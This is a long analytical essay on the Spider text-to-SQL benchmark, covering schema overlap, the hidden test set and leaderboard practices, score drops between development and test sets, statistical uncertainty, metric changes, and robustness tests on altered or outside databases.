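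The scores for separate parts of the query also can't separate the effect of new schemas from the effect of new queries, because a system that recognises a paraphrase and reuses the stored query gets its columns right too. Isolating the effect of the schema requires a third condition, with new queries on familiar databases. Shaw and colleagues later tested T5 in that condition, and new query templates alone lowered its score by 22.7 points. The experiment by Yu and colleagues is therefore strong evidence that the top system on the question split was not the best on new databases, but weaker evidence that unfamiliar columns were the whole reason.

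A stronger system from two years later also did much worse on new databases. Wang, Lapata and Titov (2020), in *Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, put 80% of the questions about each training and development database into a new training set and tested on the remaining 20%. Their parser scored 78.2% on this test and 56.4% on the normal development set, whose databases were new to the parser, even though it had more training examples in the normal setup. They warn that the comparison is approximate because the test questions differ. Their random split also leaves paraphrases in both the training and test sets.

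Their main result came from changing the training so that each step adjusts the parser on some training databases and then checks whether the adjustment also helps on others. This raised the score on new databases by 2.1 points and, somewhat to their surprise, the score on familiar databases by 1.1 points. Unlike in TypeSQL's reversal, both splits favoured the same version of the parser, so a question split doesn't always mislead.

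### How new is a held-out schema?

*Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026), a survey of language-model systems, says the separate databases ensure that test scores reflect generalisation to unseen schemas instead of memorisation. This is right in the narrow sense that no training question is about a test database, but a test database can still resemble the training databases in many ways.

Spider's split separates databases but not domains, so a test database may cover the same subject as a training database. Its 200 databases span 138 domains, so at least 62 databases repeat a domain. Yu and colleagues wrote that Spider tests systems on new domains as well as new schemas, but they also mention that a few domains, such as flight information, have several databases.

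Spider's creators did not report how much the training and test schemas overlap. The closest thing to a measurement comes from *DBRouting* (Mandal, Patidar and colleagues, 2025), which is about a different task, choosing the right database for a question. *DBRouting* sorts the 140 new training databases and the 20 development databases by subject. It sorts the two lists separately, but the names suggest many matches between them.

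| Subject | Training databases | Development databases |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | `flight_1`, `flight_4`, `flight_company` | `flight_2` |
| Elections | `voter_2`, `election` | `voter_1` |
| Networks | `network_2` | `network_1` |
| Music | `music_1`, `music_2`, `musical` | `singer`, `concert_singer`, `orchestra` |
| Colleges | `college_1`, `college_2`, `student_1` | `course_teach`, `student_transcripts_tracking` |
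| Documents | `cre_Doc_Tracking_DB`, `cre_Doc_Control_Systems` | `cre_Doc_Template_Mgt` |
| Employees | `company_employee`, `hr_1` | `employee_hire_evaluation` |

By this rough count, half of the development databases have a counterpart in the training set, but others, such as those on dog kennels and poker players, have no obvious one.

Databases on the same subject often have similar columns. Mandal and colleagues examined 100 questions for which at least one of two methods had chosen the wrong database. In 34 of them, the confusion was between databases on the same subject. One question asked for the name and distance of an aircraft. The correct database was `flight_1`, but the methods chose `aircraft` or `flight_company`, which also list aircraft names and ID numbers. All three databases are in the training set. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison between training and test schemas,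 so how much such overlap contributes to Spider scores is unknown.

The same question can also recur, as "Count the number of accounts" does with three different training databases. The queries count as different only because the tables differ, so a system that has learned to answer the question for one database needs little more than the right table name to answer it for another.

### Plain names and helpful questions

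A new schema is much easier to use when its names are plain words. Real databases are full of abbreviations, and Yu and colleagues rewrote the ones in Spider by hand, changing `stu_id` to "student id". The download lists both versions, such as the original column name `CountryCode` and the cleaned name "country code" in a database of countries and cities. A system can match the question to the cleaned name and then use the original in its query.

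The questions also tend to use those names. Suhr and colleagues estimated that at least 72.4% of the questions in Spider's development set mention every column that the gold query compares with a value. One example asks for the emails of professionals "who live in the state of Hawaii or the state of Wisconsin", and the column is called `state`. In the eight older datasets they checked, the share ranged from 0% for Restaurants to 32.4% for GeoQuery. The ATIS question "Flights from Phoenix to Milwaukee" mentions no columns, and its gold query has to join five tables, counting repeated copies, to find the flights.

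Wang and colleagues argue that the student annotators tended to reuse the schema's words because they had it in front of them while writing the questions. Users who don't know the schema would use their own words.

Systems benefited greatly from this shared vocabulary. The parser by Wang and colleagues has a component that matches words in the question with table and column names, and removing it lowered the parser's score on the development set from an average of 55.6% to 38.2%. Much of the parser's success on new schemas therefore came from word matching, which works only when questions and schemas use the same words. Later tests with reworded questions confirmed that word matching is fragile.

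### Small schemas and no outside knowledge

Most schemas in Spider leave few tables to choose from. *Calibrated Bayesian Selection of Schema Subgraphs for Database Question Answering* (2026) examined 459 Spider questions whose gold query uses at least two tables. The median database had four tables and the median query needed two, so a system picking two tables would have six possible pairs. In 11.0% of cases, the query needed every table in the database. On BIRD, the median database had eight tables, which makes 28 pairs, and only 0.8% of queries needed every table.

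Within Spider, Yu and colleagues found that accuracy went down as the number of foreign keys linking a database's tables went up. A database with more foreign keys is usually larger, with more columns to choose from, and its questions more often require joins. A score averaged over mostly small databases therefore overstates how well the same system would handle a large one.

The annotators also left out questions that need knowledge from outside the database, including some that a human analyst would find easy. For example, answering "Display the employee id for the employees who report to John" requires knowing that people report to their manager, because the relevant column is called `manager_id`. The annotators also excluded questions about how long someone lived when the table has only the years of birth and death.

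Some of this knowledge is specific to one database, so leaving it out matters more. Suhr and colleagues point out that in GeoQuery, the "smallest" city is the one with the fewest people, but the "smallest" state is the one with the least area. The state table also has a population column, so the schema alone doesn't show which meaning is intended. Learning such conventions is a large part of getting used to a new database, and Spider mostly doesn't test it.

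The same small group wrote the training and test questions and followed the same rules for choosing between equivalent queries. A system could learn those conventions from the 140 training databases and apply them to the 40 test databases, but databases from another organisation would come with different conventions.

### The reasons for simplifying

Yu and colleagues disclosed these choices and explained most of them. They cleaned the names so that systems would have to interpret questions but not decipher abbreviations. They accepted that real users ask ambiguous questions, but thought the system should respond by asking for clarification, which would need a different kind of dataset. Ambiguity is also harder to handle across databases. A system trained on a single database can learn from many examples whether a request for a class means its name or its ID, but it has no such examples for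 a new database.

They gave similar reasons for not scoring the values in a query, such as the 34 in the question about people called Alice. They argued that most users know which values they want but not how to write the SQL, and that an interface could let them look up the exact value. This is the least convincing of their reasons, because a query with the wrong value gives a wrong answer even if its structure is right. They planned for execution accuracy, but assumed that systems would be given a list of the correct values and would only have to put them in the right places. In January 2020 they published stricter guidance that required systems to find the values themselves in the question or the database, or to generate them.

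Their other argument was that the task was hard enough. That was true in 2018, when the best system got about one question in eight right under the database split. Adding abbreviations or ambiguous questions would have pushed the scores closer to zero. With all systems near the bottom, their ranking would have meant little, as Finegan-Dollak and colleagues had found on Advising. But the argument depended on low scores, and by November 2023 the leading entry on Yale's *Spider 1.0* leaderboard had reached 81.5% exact set match on the hidden test set.

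## Spider's hidden test set in use

For the first few months after Spider's release, nobody outside the team could get a score on its test set. The leaderboard's earliest entries, from September 2018, are Yale's own systems and older ones that Yale had adapted. On 14 January 2019, Yu and colleagues published instructions for outside teams, and the next entry appeared on the leaderboard six weeks later.

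### Sending in a model

Teams sent the organisers their model rather than its answers. The clearest description of the procedure is in Yale & Salesforce's *SParC 1.0*, the website of a sister benchmark in which each question builds on earlier ones. When a team was satisfied with its results on the development set, it submitted its model. The organisers ran the model on the development set and the hidden test set and returned official scores for both.

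The organisers ran each model on the hidden test set themselves, which was a stronger safeguard than WikiSQL's honour system. A team that sends in answers has to see the questions first, and could write some of the queries by hand. The organisers also ran the model on the development set, which let them check the score its makers had reported.

The procedure became harder to use as models grew. *CodeS* reported only development scores because the submission platform's hardware could not run its models. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Style Prompting for Text-to-SQL* (2023) also used only the development set, explaining that the test set was unavailable, although Yale added a dozen entries to one of its two rankings that year. Yale's website lists ten more papers with development scores only, and the hidden test set provides no check on results like these.

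Eight entries on the leaderboard use GPT-4, ChatGPT or Codex, which OpenAI offered only as online services, so teams could not give the models themselves to Yale. Whoever ran these systems had to send the test questions and schemas to an outside company. This means that from April 2023 at the latest, the test set was hidden from competing teams but not from a company that supplied some of them with models.

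### The end of submissions

The last entries on Yale's leaderboard date from 2 November 2023. By March 2025 the website no longer invited submissions, and the public download included the test set.

Yale probably released the test set in early 2024, but the evidence for this date is indirect. *Semantic Parsing on spider*, a community list of published results, gives a test score of 87.6% for PET-SQL, a system from a March 2024 paper. That score would have put PET-SQL second in Yale's execution ranking, but it does not appear there. *The Dawn of Natural Language to SQL* (2024) reports a test score of 87% for another system missing from the ranking. However, *SQLfuse* (2024) still called the test set undisclosed in July, perhaps repeating an older description. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Spider*, which describes a widely used copy of the data, still listed only the training and development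 sets in October 2024.

XiYan-SQL is listed at 89.65% on the community list in November 2024, three points above the best published system on Yale's leaderboard. By then its makers could probably run the test themselves as often as they liked, so its score is weaker evidence than the one on Yale's leaderboard.

### Lower scores on the hidden databases

Yale's exact-match ranking has 84 entries, 74 of which show both a development and a test score. On average, those 74 scored 4.4 points lower on the test set. Only six scored higher: the five entries from September 2018 and the anonymous leader, MiniSeek.

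The drop from the development set to the test set varied a lot between systems. RYANSQL v2, from February 2020, scored 70.6% on the development set and 60.6% on the test set. RATSQL v2 with the language model BERT, from two months earlier, scored 65.8% and 61.9%. RYANSQL v2 therefore led by 4.8 points on the public development set but trailed by 1.3 on the hidden test set. DIN-SQL, which gives GPT-4 worked examples in its prompt, barely dropped, from 60.1% to 60.0%.

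The table shows the ten best test scores below MiniSeek's. Most names after the plus signs are components a team added, such as a pretrained language model.

| System | Dev | Test | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphix-3B + PICARD | 77.1 | 74.0 | 3.1 |
| CatSQL + GraPPa | 78.6 | 73.9 | 4.7 |
| SHiP + PICARD | 77.2 | 73.1 | 4.1 |
| G³R + LGESQL + ELECTRA | 78.1 | 72.9 | 5.2 |
| RESDSQL + T5-1.1 (xl) | 78.1 | 72.4 | 5.7 |
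| T5-SR | 77.2 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
| N-best List Rerankers + PICARD | 76.4 | 72.2 | 4.2 |
| S²SQL + ELECTRA | 76.4 | 72.1 | 4.3 |
| RESDSQL-3B + NatSQL | 80.5 | 72.0 | 8.5 |
| LGESQL + ELECTRA | 75.1 | 72.0 | 3.1 |

RESDSQL-3B has the best development score on the whole leaderboard but ties for last among these ten systems on the test set. Graphix-3B ranks first of the ten on the test set and seventh on the development set. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.25, so the development scores only weakly predict how these ten systems rank on the hidden questions.

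Across all 74 systems, the rank correlation is about 0.99. Test scores on the whole leaderboard range from 4.8% to 81.5%, so a drop of a few points hardly changes the order. The ten systems in the table are within two points of each other, so small differences in how much each one loses can rearrange them completely. Their correlation of 0.25 also depends heavily on RESDSQL-3B, without which the correlation among the remaining nine is about 0.65.

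The development set was thus good enough to tell a 2019 system from a 2022 one. But it was a poor guide for choosing among the leading systems of 2022, and people usually consult a leaderboard to make that kind of choice.

### How much could be chance?

Even the hidden scores are estimates from a limited number of questions. If *p* is the share of correct answers and the *n* questions are independent, the standard error, which measures how far a score typically lies from its long-run value, is

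√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.72 × 0.28 / 2,147) ≈ 0.0097,

or about one percentage point for a system that scores 72%. A 95% confidence interval would extend nearly two points in each direction, as wide on each side as the whole range of test scores in the table.

But Spider's questions come in groups of about 54 per database, and a system that misunderstands a confusing column may get many questions about that database wrong. Survey statisticians handle such groups by multiplying the standard error by

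√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of questions per database and *ρ* measures how strongly results on the same database go together. It is 0 if one result tells nothing about the next, and 1 if a system gets either every question about a database right or none.

Yale published only total scores, so any value of *ρ* is an assumption. The table shows what three values would imply if all databases were the same size.

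| Assumed *ρ* | Equivalent number of independent test questions | Standard error, test score of 72% | Standard error, dev score of 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,147 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | about 590 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | about 340 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

A correlation of zero between results on questions from the same database is hard to believe. When Yu and colleagues tested the sequence-to-sequence network with attention on a question split, it scored 16.0% on the development part and 15.9% on the test part. On the database split, it scored 1.8% and 4.8%. If the questions were independent, that three-point gap would be nearly five standard errors, so the choice of databases for each part clearly affects the scores.

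These standard errors estimate how much a single system's score might change with a new set of databases. Comparisons between two systems can be more precise because both answer the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises both scores. Only the questions that exactly one system gets right affect the difference. If *d* is the share of such questions and *δ* is the difference in scores, the standard error of the difference is √((*d* − *δ*²)/*n*) for *n* independent questions.

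Suppose that Graphix-3B and RESDSQL-3B differed on 15% of the test questions. The standard error of their difference would be about 0.8 points, so Graphix-3B's two-point lead would probably not be luck, at least before allowing for the grouping of questions by database. The gaps between neighbours in the ranking could more easily be luck. S²SQL leads RESDSQL-3B by 0.1 points, or about two questions.

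### Why did scores fall?

Tuning on the development set is the most obvious explanation for drops in score on the test set. Teams tried changes on the development set and kept those that raised the score, and some of these changes will have worked better on its 20 databases than on other databases. The highest development score on the leaderboard is especially likely to be inflated in this way, which fits RESDSQL-3B's large drop.

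A drop of eight or ten points is too large to explain by picking the luckiest of many equally good versions. If a team tries ten such versions and their development scores vary independently with a standard error of 1.3 points, the best score will exceed the true accuracy by about two points on average, and by less if the versions share mistakes. The rest of the drop must have another cause, such as a design that happens to fit the development databases.

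The average drop also fell over time, from 5.5 points for entries from February 2019 to April 2020 to 4.4 points for later ones. It should have grown if teams were fitting their systems ever more closely to the development set. This comparison is rough because Yale corrected the test set between the two periods and the later systems used better language models. Direct evidence on repeated use of a test set comes from image recognition and Kaggle's prediction contests.

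The test databases may be harder, which would explain why nearly every system lost a few points. The 68 drops are not independent evidence of this, however, because all the systems faced the same 20 development databases and 40 test databases. If *ρ* is 0.05, the standard error of the difference between a development score of 77% and a test score of 72% is about three points. An average drop of 4.4 points could then easily result from how the databases were divided between the two sets.

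Three sets of results do not fit the idea that the test databases are uniformly harder. All the 2018 systems did better on the test set, but they got mostly easy questions right, so their scores show little about how hard the rest were. DIN-SQL with GPT-4 scored the same on both sets. MiniSeek scored 80.3% on the development set and 81.5% on the test set. DIN-SQL prompted a general model instead of training one on thousands of Spider questions, so it may have had less opportunity to fit the development databases. Its equal scores also give no sign that GPT-4 had memorised the published gold queries, a risk that *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models in Text-to-SQL* (2024) examines with a new dataset.

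The most plausible explanation is that the choice of databases caused much of the shared drop of four or five points, and that tuning caused part of the extra drop in cases like RYANSQL v2. The total scores cannot confirm this. Now that the test set is public, researchers could rerun the systems whose code survives and compare their scores on each database to see whether a few difficult databases cause most of the drop.

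### Changes to the questions and the marking

A hidden test set also has to stay the same for its scores to be comparable, and Spider's marking changed within weeks of publication. The best baseline's score is 9.7% in the conference abstract by Yu and colleagues but 12.4% on the leaderboard. On 25 October 2018 the team corrected the marking script and updated the baseline results. The correction cannot by itself explain the rise, because it made the script also check the table in queries that count rows, and a stricter check cannot raise a score. On the same day the team also fixed small bugs in how it broke the queries into parts, and it may have retrained the baselines.

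The 2020 corrections had a longer-lasting effect on the ranking. According to a notice on the leaderboard, test results after 2 May 2020 use the corrected data. Of the 84 entries in the exact-match ranking, 35 are older than that but appear in the same list as the newer ones. RATSQL with BERT, for example, rose from 61.9% in December 2019 to 65.6% on 2 May 2020. The second entry is a new version of the system, but its date is also the cut-off, so some of the 3.7-point gain may come from corrected gold queries. The corrections changed about 4% of development examples and presumably a similar share of test examples, which is enough to matter for the ranking.

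The organisers had received the models themselves, so they could in principle have rerun the old entries on the corrected questions, but the notice suggests that they did not. Because the test set was hidden, only the organisers could recompute the scores.

### A better measure that the leaderboard did not show

In November 2020, Yu and colleagues announced that test-suite accuracy would become Spider's official metric. They made the change because of a study by Zhong and colleagues, who had found that the exact-match script ignored the conditions joining tables.

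That bug had little effect on easy questions. Their queries seldom join tables, so the script could check most of what they contained. Kendall's coefficient between the script's ranking of the 21 systems and the test suite's was 0.86 on easy questions but only 0.20 on the hardest.

Even with the bug fixed, exact set match could hide progress. Zhong and colleagues found that it underestimated one system with a test-suite accuracy of 61% by eight points, ranking it below five less accurate systems. On the hard questions, agreement between the rankings by exact set match and by test-suite accuracy was only about 0.75.

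Zhong and colleagues manually examined 100 queries that the test suite accepted but exact set match rejected. All 100 were correct. Many joined an unnecessary table, which wastes time but does not change the result.

Running the gold queries on the full test suite took 75 minutes on a single processor, compared with about one minute for the original databases, which is still practical for most research groups. A single randomly generated database would have produced the same results as the whole suite on these 21 systems. Zhong and colleagues still recommended the full suite because a different system might make mistakes that one database would not reveal. They also warned that the metric would need checking again once researchers began to optimise for it.

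All these results concern the development set, so they do not show how often the official metrics misjudged answers on the hidden test set.

More than four years after the announcement, Yale's leaderboard still had two rankings, one for exact set match without values and one for "execution with values", and neither mentioned test-suite accuracy. The two rankings often differed on the leading systems, as the test scores below show.

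| System | Exact set match | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniSeek | 81.5 | 91.2 |
| DPG-SQL + GPT-4 | 64.7 | 85.6 |
| DIN-SQL + GPT-4 | 60.0 | 85.3 |
| RESDSQL-3B + NatSQL | 72.0 | 79.9 |
| DIN-SQL + Codex | 57.0 | 78.2 |
| CatSQL + GraPPa | 73.9 | 78.0 |
| Graphix-3B + PICARD | 74.0 | 77.6 |

DIN-SQL with GPT-4 scores 14 points below Graphix-3B on exact set match but almost eight points above it on execution accuracy. Zhong and colleagues found execution accuracy to be 6.5 points too high, which would not account for the 25-point gap between DIN-SQL's two scores. More likely, GPT-4 wrote many correct queries in a form that Spider's annotators would not have used.

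RESDSQL-3B again looks better on execution. When it entered the leaderboard in February 2023, it had the highest execution score, two points ahead of Graphix-3B. Its fall among the top ten on exact set match may therefore reflect correct queries written in unconventional ways as well as wrong ones.

### MiniSeek

MiniSeek entered on 2 November 2023 and came first in both rankings, by margins too large to be due to chance. Its execution accuracy was 91.2%, which was 4.6 points (about 99 questions) above the next system, DAIL-SQL with GPT-4. On exact set match, it led Graphix-3B by 7.5 points (about 161 questions).

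MiniSeek's makers remain anonymous. Its entry read "Code and paper coming soon", and still did in March 2025, sixteen months later. Yale also listed the next system in each ranking as joint first with MiniSeek, without explaining why.

MiniSeek's exact-match score was slightly below RESDSQL-3B's on the development set but rose 1.2 points on the test set. This is unusual, since the ten systems behind it lost an average of 4.8 points. A similar loss would have put MiniSeek at about 75.5%, just ahead of Graphix-3B. Unlike the listed systems that prompt GPT-4 or Codex, MiniSeek has a high exact-match score, which suggests that its makers trained it on Spider's examples or otherwise taught it the annotators' conventions.

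MiniSeek's result has several possible explanations. The system may have handled new databases better than any before it, or its developers may have tuned it less on the development set. Its training data may have included some of the public sources of Spider's databases. The test questions may also have leaked, though nothing on the leaderboard points to misconduct. Deciding among these explanations would require access to the system, or at least a description of its training data. The score shows only that MiniSeek's queries returned the right results on 91.2% of the test questions.

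Teams on this leaderboard often published nothing. Hättasch, Geisler and Binnig, in *Netted?!* (2021), examined the exact-match ranking in June 2021, when it had 62 entries for 51 approaches. They found publications for 36 and at least some usable code for 20. Only two of the top ten entries, whose code would have been most useful, provided any. Of the 15 code repositories they examined, nine offered trained models, and two were set up for use on other people's data.

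Hättasch and colleagues accepted anonymity while a paper is under review, but argued that organisers should require a publication and code once a team reveals its name. MiniSeek's makers never revealed their name, so this rule would not have covered them, but a time limit on anonymous entries would have. In March 2025, 32 of the 84 entries in the exact-match ranking were still anonymous, including some from 2019.

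An unexplained score can still become the accepted record. *Spider 2.0* introduced a harder successor benchmark in late 2024, and its abstract compares the 21.3% scored on it by an agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview with 91.2% on the original Spider. The sentence reads as if the same agent achieved both scores, but 91.2% is exactly MiniSeek's score and probably comes from the leaderboard.

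## Testing Spider-trained systems on other databases and reworded questions

Spider's held-out databases have new schemas, but their questions come from the same annotators as the training questions. When people ask about databases from outside Spider, their questions also differ in wording and in the information they ask for. From 2020 to 2023, several groups tested how Spider-trained systems performed under these differences, using outside databases and altered copies of Spider's own questions.

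### Eight older datasets as unseen databases

Suhr and colleagues used eight datasets that predate Spider, including GeoQuery, ATIS and Advising, only for testing. Because six of the eight also appear in Spider's training set, the researchers trained their system only on Spider's own 7,000 questions plus WikiSQL. The system scored 65.0% exact set match on Spider's development set, a competitive result in early 2020.

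Many gold queries in the older datasets return an empty table, so any wrong query that also returns nothing counts as correct. On the full Restaurants dataset, a program that returned nothing for every question would have scored 51.6%, more than the real system's 45.2%. Suhr and colleagues therefore removed questions whose gold query returns an empty table, returns several columns, or needs a value that the question does not contain. This left 27 of 378 questions for Restaurants and 309 of 2,858 for Advising.

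The table gives execution accuracy on the remaining questions, in per cent. The last column shows results from Deng, Awadallah and colleagues, who repeated the test with a stronger system in *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL* (2020). They combined RAT-SQL, a leading design on Spider at the time, with StruG, a language model they had trained to match words in a sentence with table columns. Their system could also search the database's contents.

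| Dataset | Questions | Suhr and colleagues | RAT-SQL + StruG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (development set) | 1,034 | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| GeoQuery | 532 | 41.6 | 59.5 |
| IMDB | 107 | 24.6 | 26.8 |
| Yelp | 54 | 19.8 | 21.6 |
| Academic | 180 | 8.2 | 18.7 |
| Restaurants | 27 | 3.7 | 40.7 |
| Advising | 309 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| ATIS | 289 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| Scholar | 394 | 0.5 | 6.3 |

Both systems did far worse on most of these databases than on Spider's. The jump on Restaurants means little, because it was measured on only 27 questions and the score varied widely between training runs.

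To find the causes, Suhr and colleagues examined 20 wrong answers from each older dataset. Some answers had several faults. In 40% of them, the system compared a value with the wrong column. When asked to list "James Bond" directors, for example, it looked for a director called James Bond instead of a film. In 31% it left out a condition, and in 29% it misread a name, for example by treating "FIN 340" as a single course name when the database stores the department and the number separately. In 20% it returned the wrong column. For "how many people live in austin", it counted rows instead of reading the population column.

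Another 27% returned a reasonable column, but not the one the dataset's annotators preferred. For "papers from 2014", the system returned titles, while the gold query returns ID numbers. Nobody could learn this convention from the schema. It affected 16 of the 20 errors from ATIS and 11 of the 20 from Yelp, but none from GeoQuery, so GeoQuery's score is better evidence of what the system could do. All 20 ATIS errors, however, compared a value with the wrong column, so the convention was not the only problem there.

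In one of their experiments, adding WikiSQL to the training data raised execution accuracy on GeoQuery from 35.6% to 41.6%, but on Spider only from 68.4% to 69.0%. A team that chose its training data by Spider score would have had little reason to include WikiSQL.

### Real column names from Kaggle

Spider's creators rewrote abbreviated column names in plain words. In *KaggleDBQA*, Lee, Polozov and Richardson (2021) tested systems without this help. They used eight databases from Kaggle, a data-science competition website, and left them as uploaded. One stores school funding data in columns called `t_fed_rev`, `c14` and `c15`. According to its documentation, `t_fed_rev` is the total federal revenue that reaches a school district through the state.

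The question writers did not need to know SQL, and they saw descriptions of the columns instead of their names. They wrote 400 questions that they thought someone might want to ask. Lee and colleagues kept 272 and set aside the rest, such as yes-or-no questions and requests for percentages, which systems of the time could not handle.

RAT-SQL scored 65.6% exact set match on Spider's hidden test set but only 13.6% on KaggleDBQA. An older system, EditSQL, fell from 53.4% to 11.7%. RAT-SQL stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 12.2 points to 1.8.

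Obscure names explain only part of the loss. Lee and colleagues made a second version of the databases with the abbreviations written out, so that `t_fed_rev` became "total federal revenue". This raised the score of a RAT-SQL model that had also trained on about ten questions from each target database from 18.0% to 23.1%, still far below its score on Spider. The queries were also harder than Spider's and the questions seldom used the column names, though the databases were not unusually large, with 2.25 tables on average.

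Adding the documentation's column descriptions to the column names left the score at about 18%, probably because the system had never seen real descriptions in training. After it had also trained on the other seven Kaggle databases, it scored 22.8% without descriptions and 26.8% with them. Lee and colleagues argue that this is a fairer test of practical use, since anyone installing such a system could spend an hour or two writing examples.

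Conventions that nobody could guess were a smaller problem here. Lee and colleagues classified ten errors per database from their best version, and only 7.5% involved an ambiguous choice of column. Missing conditions were much more common, at 32.5%. For the question "How many nuclear power plants are in preparation to be used in Japan?", the system filtered by country but did not match "in preparation" to the status "Under Construction".

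### Altering Spider's own questions

KaggleDBQA and the older datasets differ from Spider in their schemas, questions and query types all at once. Other researchers kept Spider's databases and changed one thing at a time. They had to use the development set because the test set was still hidden.

In *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021) built Spider-Syn by taking words in Spider's questions that match table or column names and replacing them with synonyms. For example, "Which courses are taught on days MTW?" became "Which curriculum are taught on days MTW?", and the gold query stayed the same. The Spider-Syn development set includes all 1,034 Spider development questions, 161 of them unchanged. The annotators picked mostly common words and did not search for ones that would confuse a particular system.

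Spider-DK adds questions that require everyday knowledge. In *Exploring Underexplored Limitations of Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Generalization*, Gan, Chen and Purver (2021) changed "Compute the average age of dogs" to ask about "abandoned dogs", which requires the condition `abandoned_y = 1`. Other questions contain traps. For example, a column called `max_speed` can lead a system to compute the maximum of the maximum speed. Spider-DK has 535 questions, including 270 that are unchanged.

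The table shows exact set match before and after the changes. For Spider-DK, the "before" column covers the 535 corresponding Spider questions. BERT and GAP are language models used to read the question and schema.

| System | Before Syn | Spider-Syn | Before DK | Spider-DK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 48.5 | 23.6 | 46.2 | 26.0 |
| IRNet | 53.2 | 28.4 | 53.8 | 33.1 |
| RAT-SQL | 62.7 | 33.6 | 61.1 | 35.8 |
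| RAT-SQL + BERT | 69.7 | 48.2 | 73.3 | 40.9 |
| RAT-SQL + GAP | not tested | not tested | 67.8 | 44.1 |

Replacing words in the questions with synonyms lowered these systems' scores by 21 to 29 points, although the databases and queries stayed the same. For RAT-SQL with BERT, the F1 score for SQL keywords fell only from 89.7 to 87.6, while the score for SELECT clauses fell from 91.0 to 69.9. The system still generally produced the right kind of query but chose the wrong columns more often.

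The Spider-Syn paper confirmed this by giving the same system the synonyms as alternative names for the columns, without retraining it. The system's score rose from 48.2% to 62.6%, recovering two-thirds of the loss. Because these were the same synonyms used in the test, 62.6% is not a fair measure of the system's ability, but the improvement is good evidence about the cause.

Deng and colleagues introduced Spider-Realistic alongside StruG. They removed or paraphrased the column names in its questions, except for the columns the user wants returned. For example, a stadium "with the highest capacity" became one "that can accommodate the most people". RAT-SQL with BERT scored 69.8% exact set match on Spider's development set and 58.1% on Spider-Realistic. Some of that drop may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than their wording, because the 508 questions in Spider-Realistic come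 from a more complex part of the development set, while the 69.8% is for the whole set.

Deng and colleagues also recalculated how often Spider's questions name the relevant columns. Suhr and colleagues had estimated 72.4%, but they included questions whose gold queries compare no column with a value and therefore have no relevant column to name. Excluding those questions lowers the share to 39.2% for Spider and from 32.4% to 3.9% for GeoQuery, so Spider's questions still name columns about ten times as often.

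*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has the most extensive set of changes. It contains about 15,000 pairs of original and altered examples, covering three kinds of change to databases, nine to questions and five to queries. To learn how people would reword questions, the researchers asked crowd workers for five paraphrases of each of 100 questions, without showing them the full schema. Only 270 of the 500 paraphrases kept the meaning. The researchers then used a language model to produce many more in the same styles, and annotators who knew SQL selected the usable ones.

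In one example, a system called PICARD correctly answered a question about the "3 youngest winners" in a tennis database, but failed once the column `winner_name` became `champ_name`. PICARD is T5-3B with value matching, plus a check on the SQL as the model writes it. Value matching shows the model which words in the question occur in the database. The table gives average execution accuracy over all 17 kinds of change.

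| System | Before | After | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICARD | 76.6 | 65.9 | 10.7 |
| SmBoP | 75.7 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| T5-3B with value matching | 71.3 | 59.9 | 11.4 |
| RAT-SQL | 69.9 | 51.2 | 18.7 |
| T5-3B | 69.2 | 57.1 | 12.1 |
| T5-Large | 64.2 | 52.4 | 11.8 |
| T5-Base | 54.3 | 40.6 | 13.7 |

The averages hide large differences between types of change. PICARD lost 2.3 points when the query changed slightly, such as when a number was replaced with a larger one, but 11.0 on reworded questions and 23.9 on altered databases. Its largest drop, from 88.7% to 43.7%, came when the database stored the same information in a different form, such as a birth year instead of an age. Even the unaltered databases were new to PICARD, so a new database can still be much easier than an equally reasonable version of it.

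### Rankings before and after the changes

The four systems tested on Spider-Syn kept their original order. On Dr.Spider, the top three also kept their places, but RAT-SQL fell from fourth to sixth. The rank correlation between the original and new rankings is about 0.89. On reworded questions alone, SmBoP lost first place. It had led PICARD by 0.6 points on the original questions but trailed it by 6.9 on the reworded ones, and T5-3B with value matching also overtook it.

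The top two systems swapped places on Spider-DK. RAT-SQL with BERT had led the GAP version by 5.5 points (about 29 questions) but finished 3.2 points behind (about 17 questions). The published percentages imply that the two were within about three questions of each other on the 270 unchanged examples, so the 265 altered ones caused the reversal. On the altered examples, the GAP version scored 27.1% and the BERT version 19.6%. IRNet, normally a much weaker system, nearly matched the BERT version at 19.2% because it uses a database of general knowledge that lists synonyms for countries, states and cities.

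The leader also changed on Spider-Realistic. RAT-SQL with GraPPa, another specialised language model, had beaten RAT-SQL with StruG on Spider's development set and, by 69.6% to 68.4%, on its hidden test set. On Spider-Realistic, StruG led by 62.2% to 59.3%, or about 15 questions. Deng and colleagues give the training data as one reason. GraPPa had trained on artificial questions with column names inserted directly, which gives a model little practice in anything but exact matching. This explanation is plausible, but StruG's creators also created the test, and the first author reworded all 508 questions himself. The same result on another group's test would be stronger evidence that StruG handles rewording better.

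Changing the data in the tables can also change the ranking. *SynSQL* (2026) generates new database contents and counts a query as correct only if it is right on both the original and the new data. Graphix then overtakes C3, another system tested on Spider, though C3 had led by only 0.25 points under the official scoring.

Most of these reversals involved systems with similar scores, some of which had gained more than others from matching column names. Large gaps mostly remained. RAT-SQL was an exception, as it had led T5-Large by 5.7 points but fell 1.2 points behind it on Dr.Spider.

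### New queries on familiar databases

Shaw and colleagues tested T5 on other splits besides the new-template split, where it lost 22.7 points, to separate the effect of new queries from that of new schemas. Their set of splits, Spider-SSP, uses the same 51 Spider databases for training and testing. For a small and a large version of T5, the table compares exact set match on these splits with exact set match on Spider's development set, whose databases were not in the training data.

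| Test | T5-Base | T5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar databases, random split | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Familiar databases, new query templates | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| Familiar databases, new combinations of known parts | 60.9 | 69.6 |
| Familiar databases, longer questions | 49.0 | 56.7 |
| New databases | 57.1 | 70.0 |

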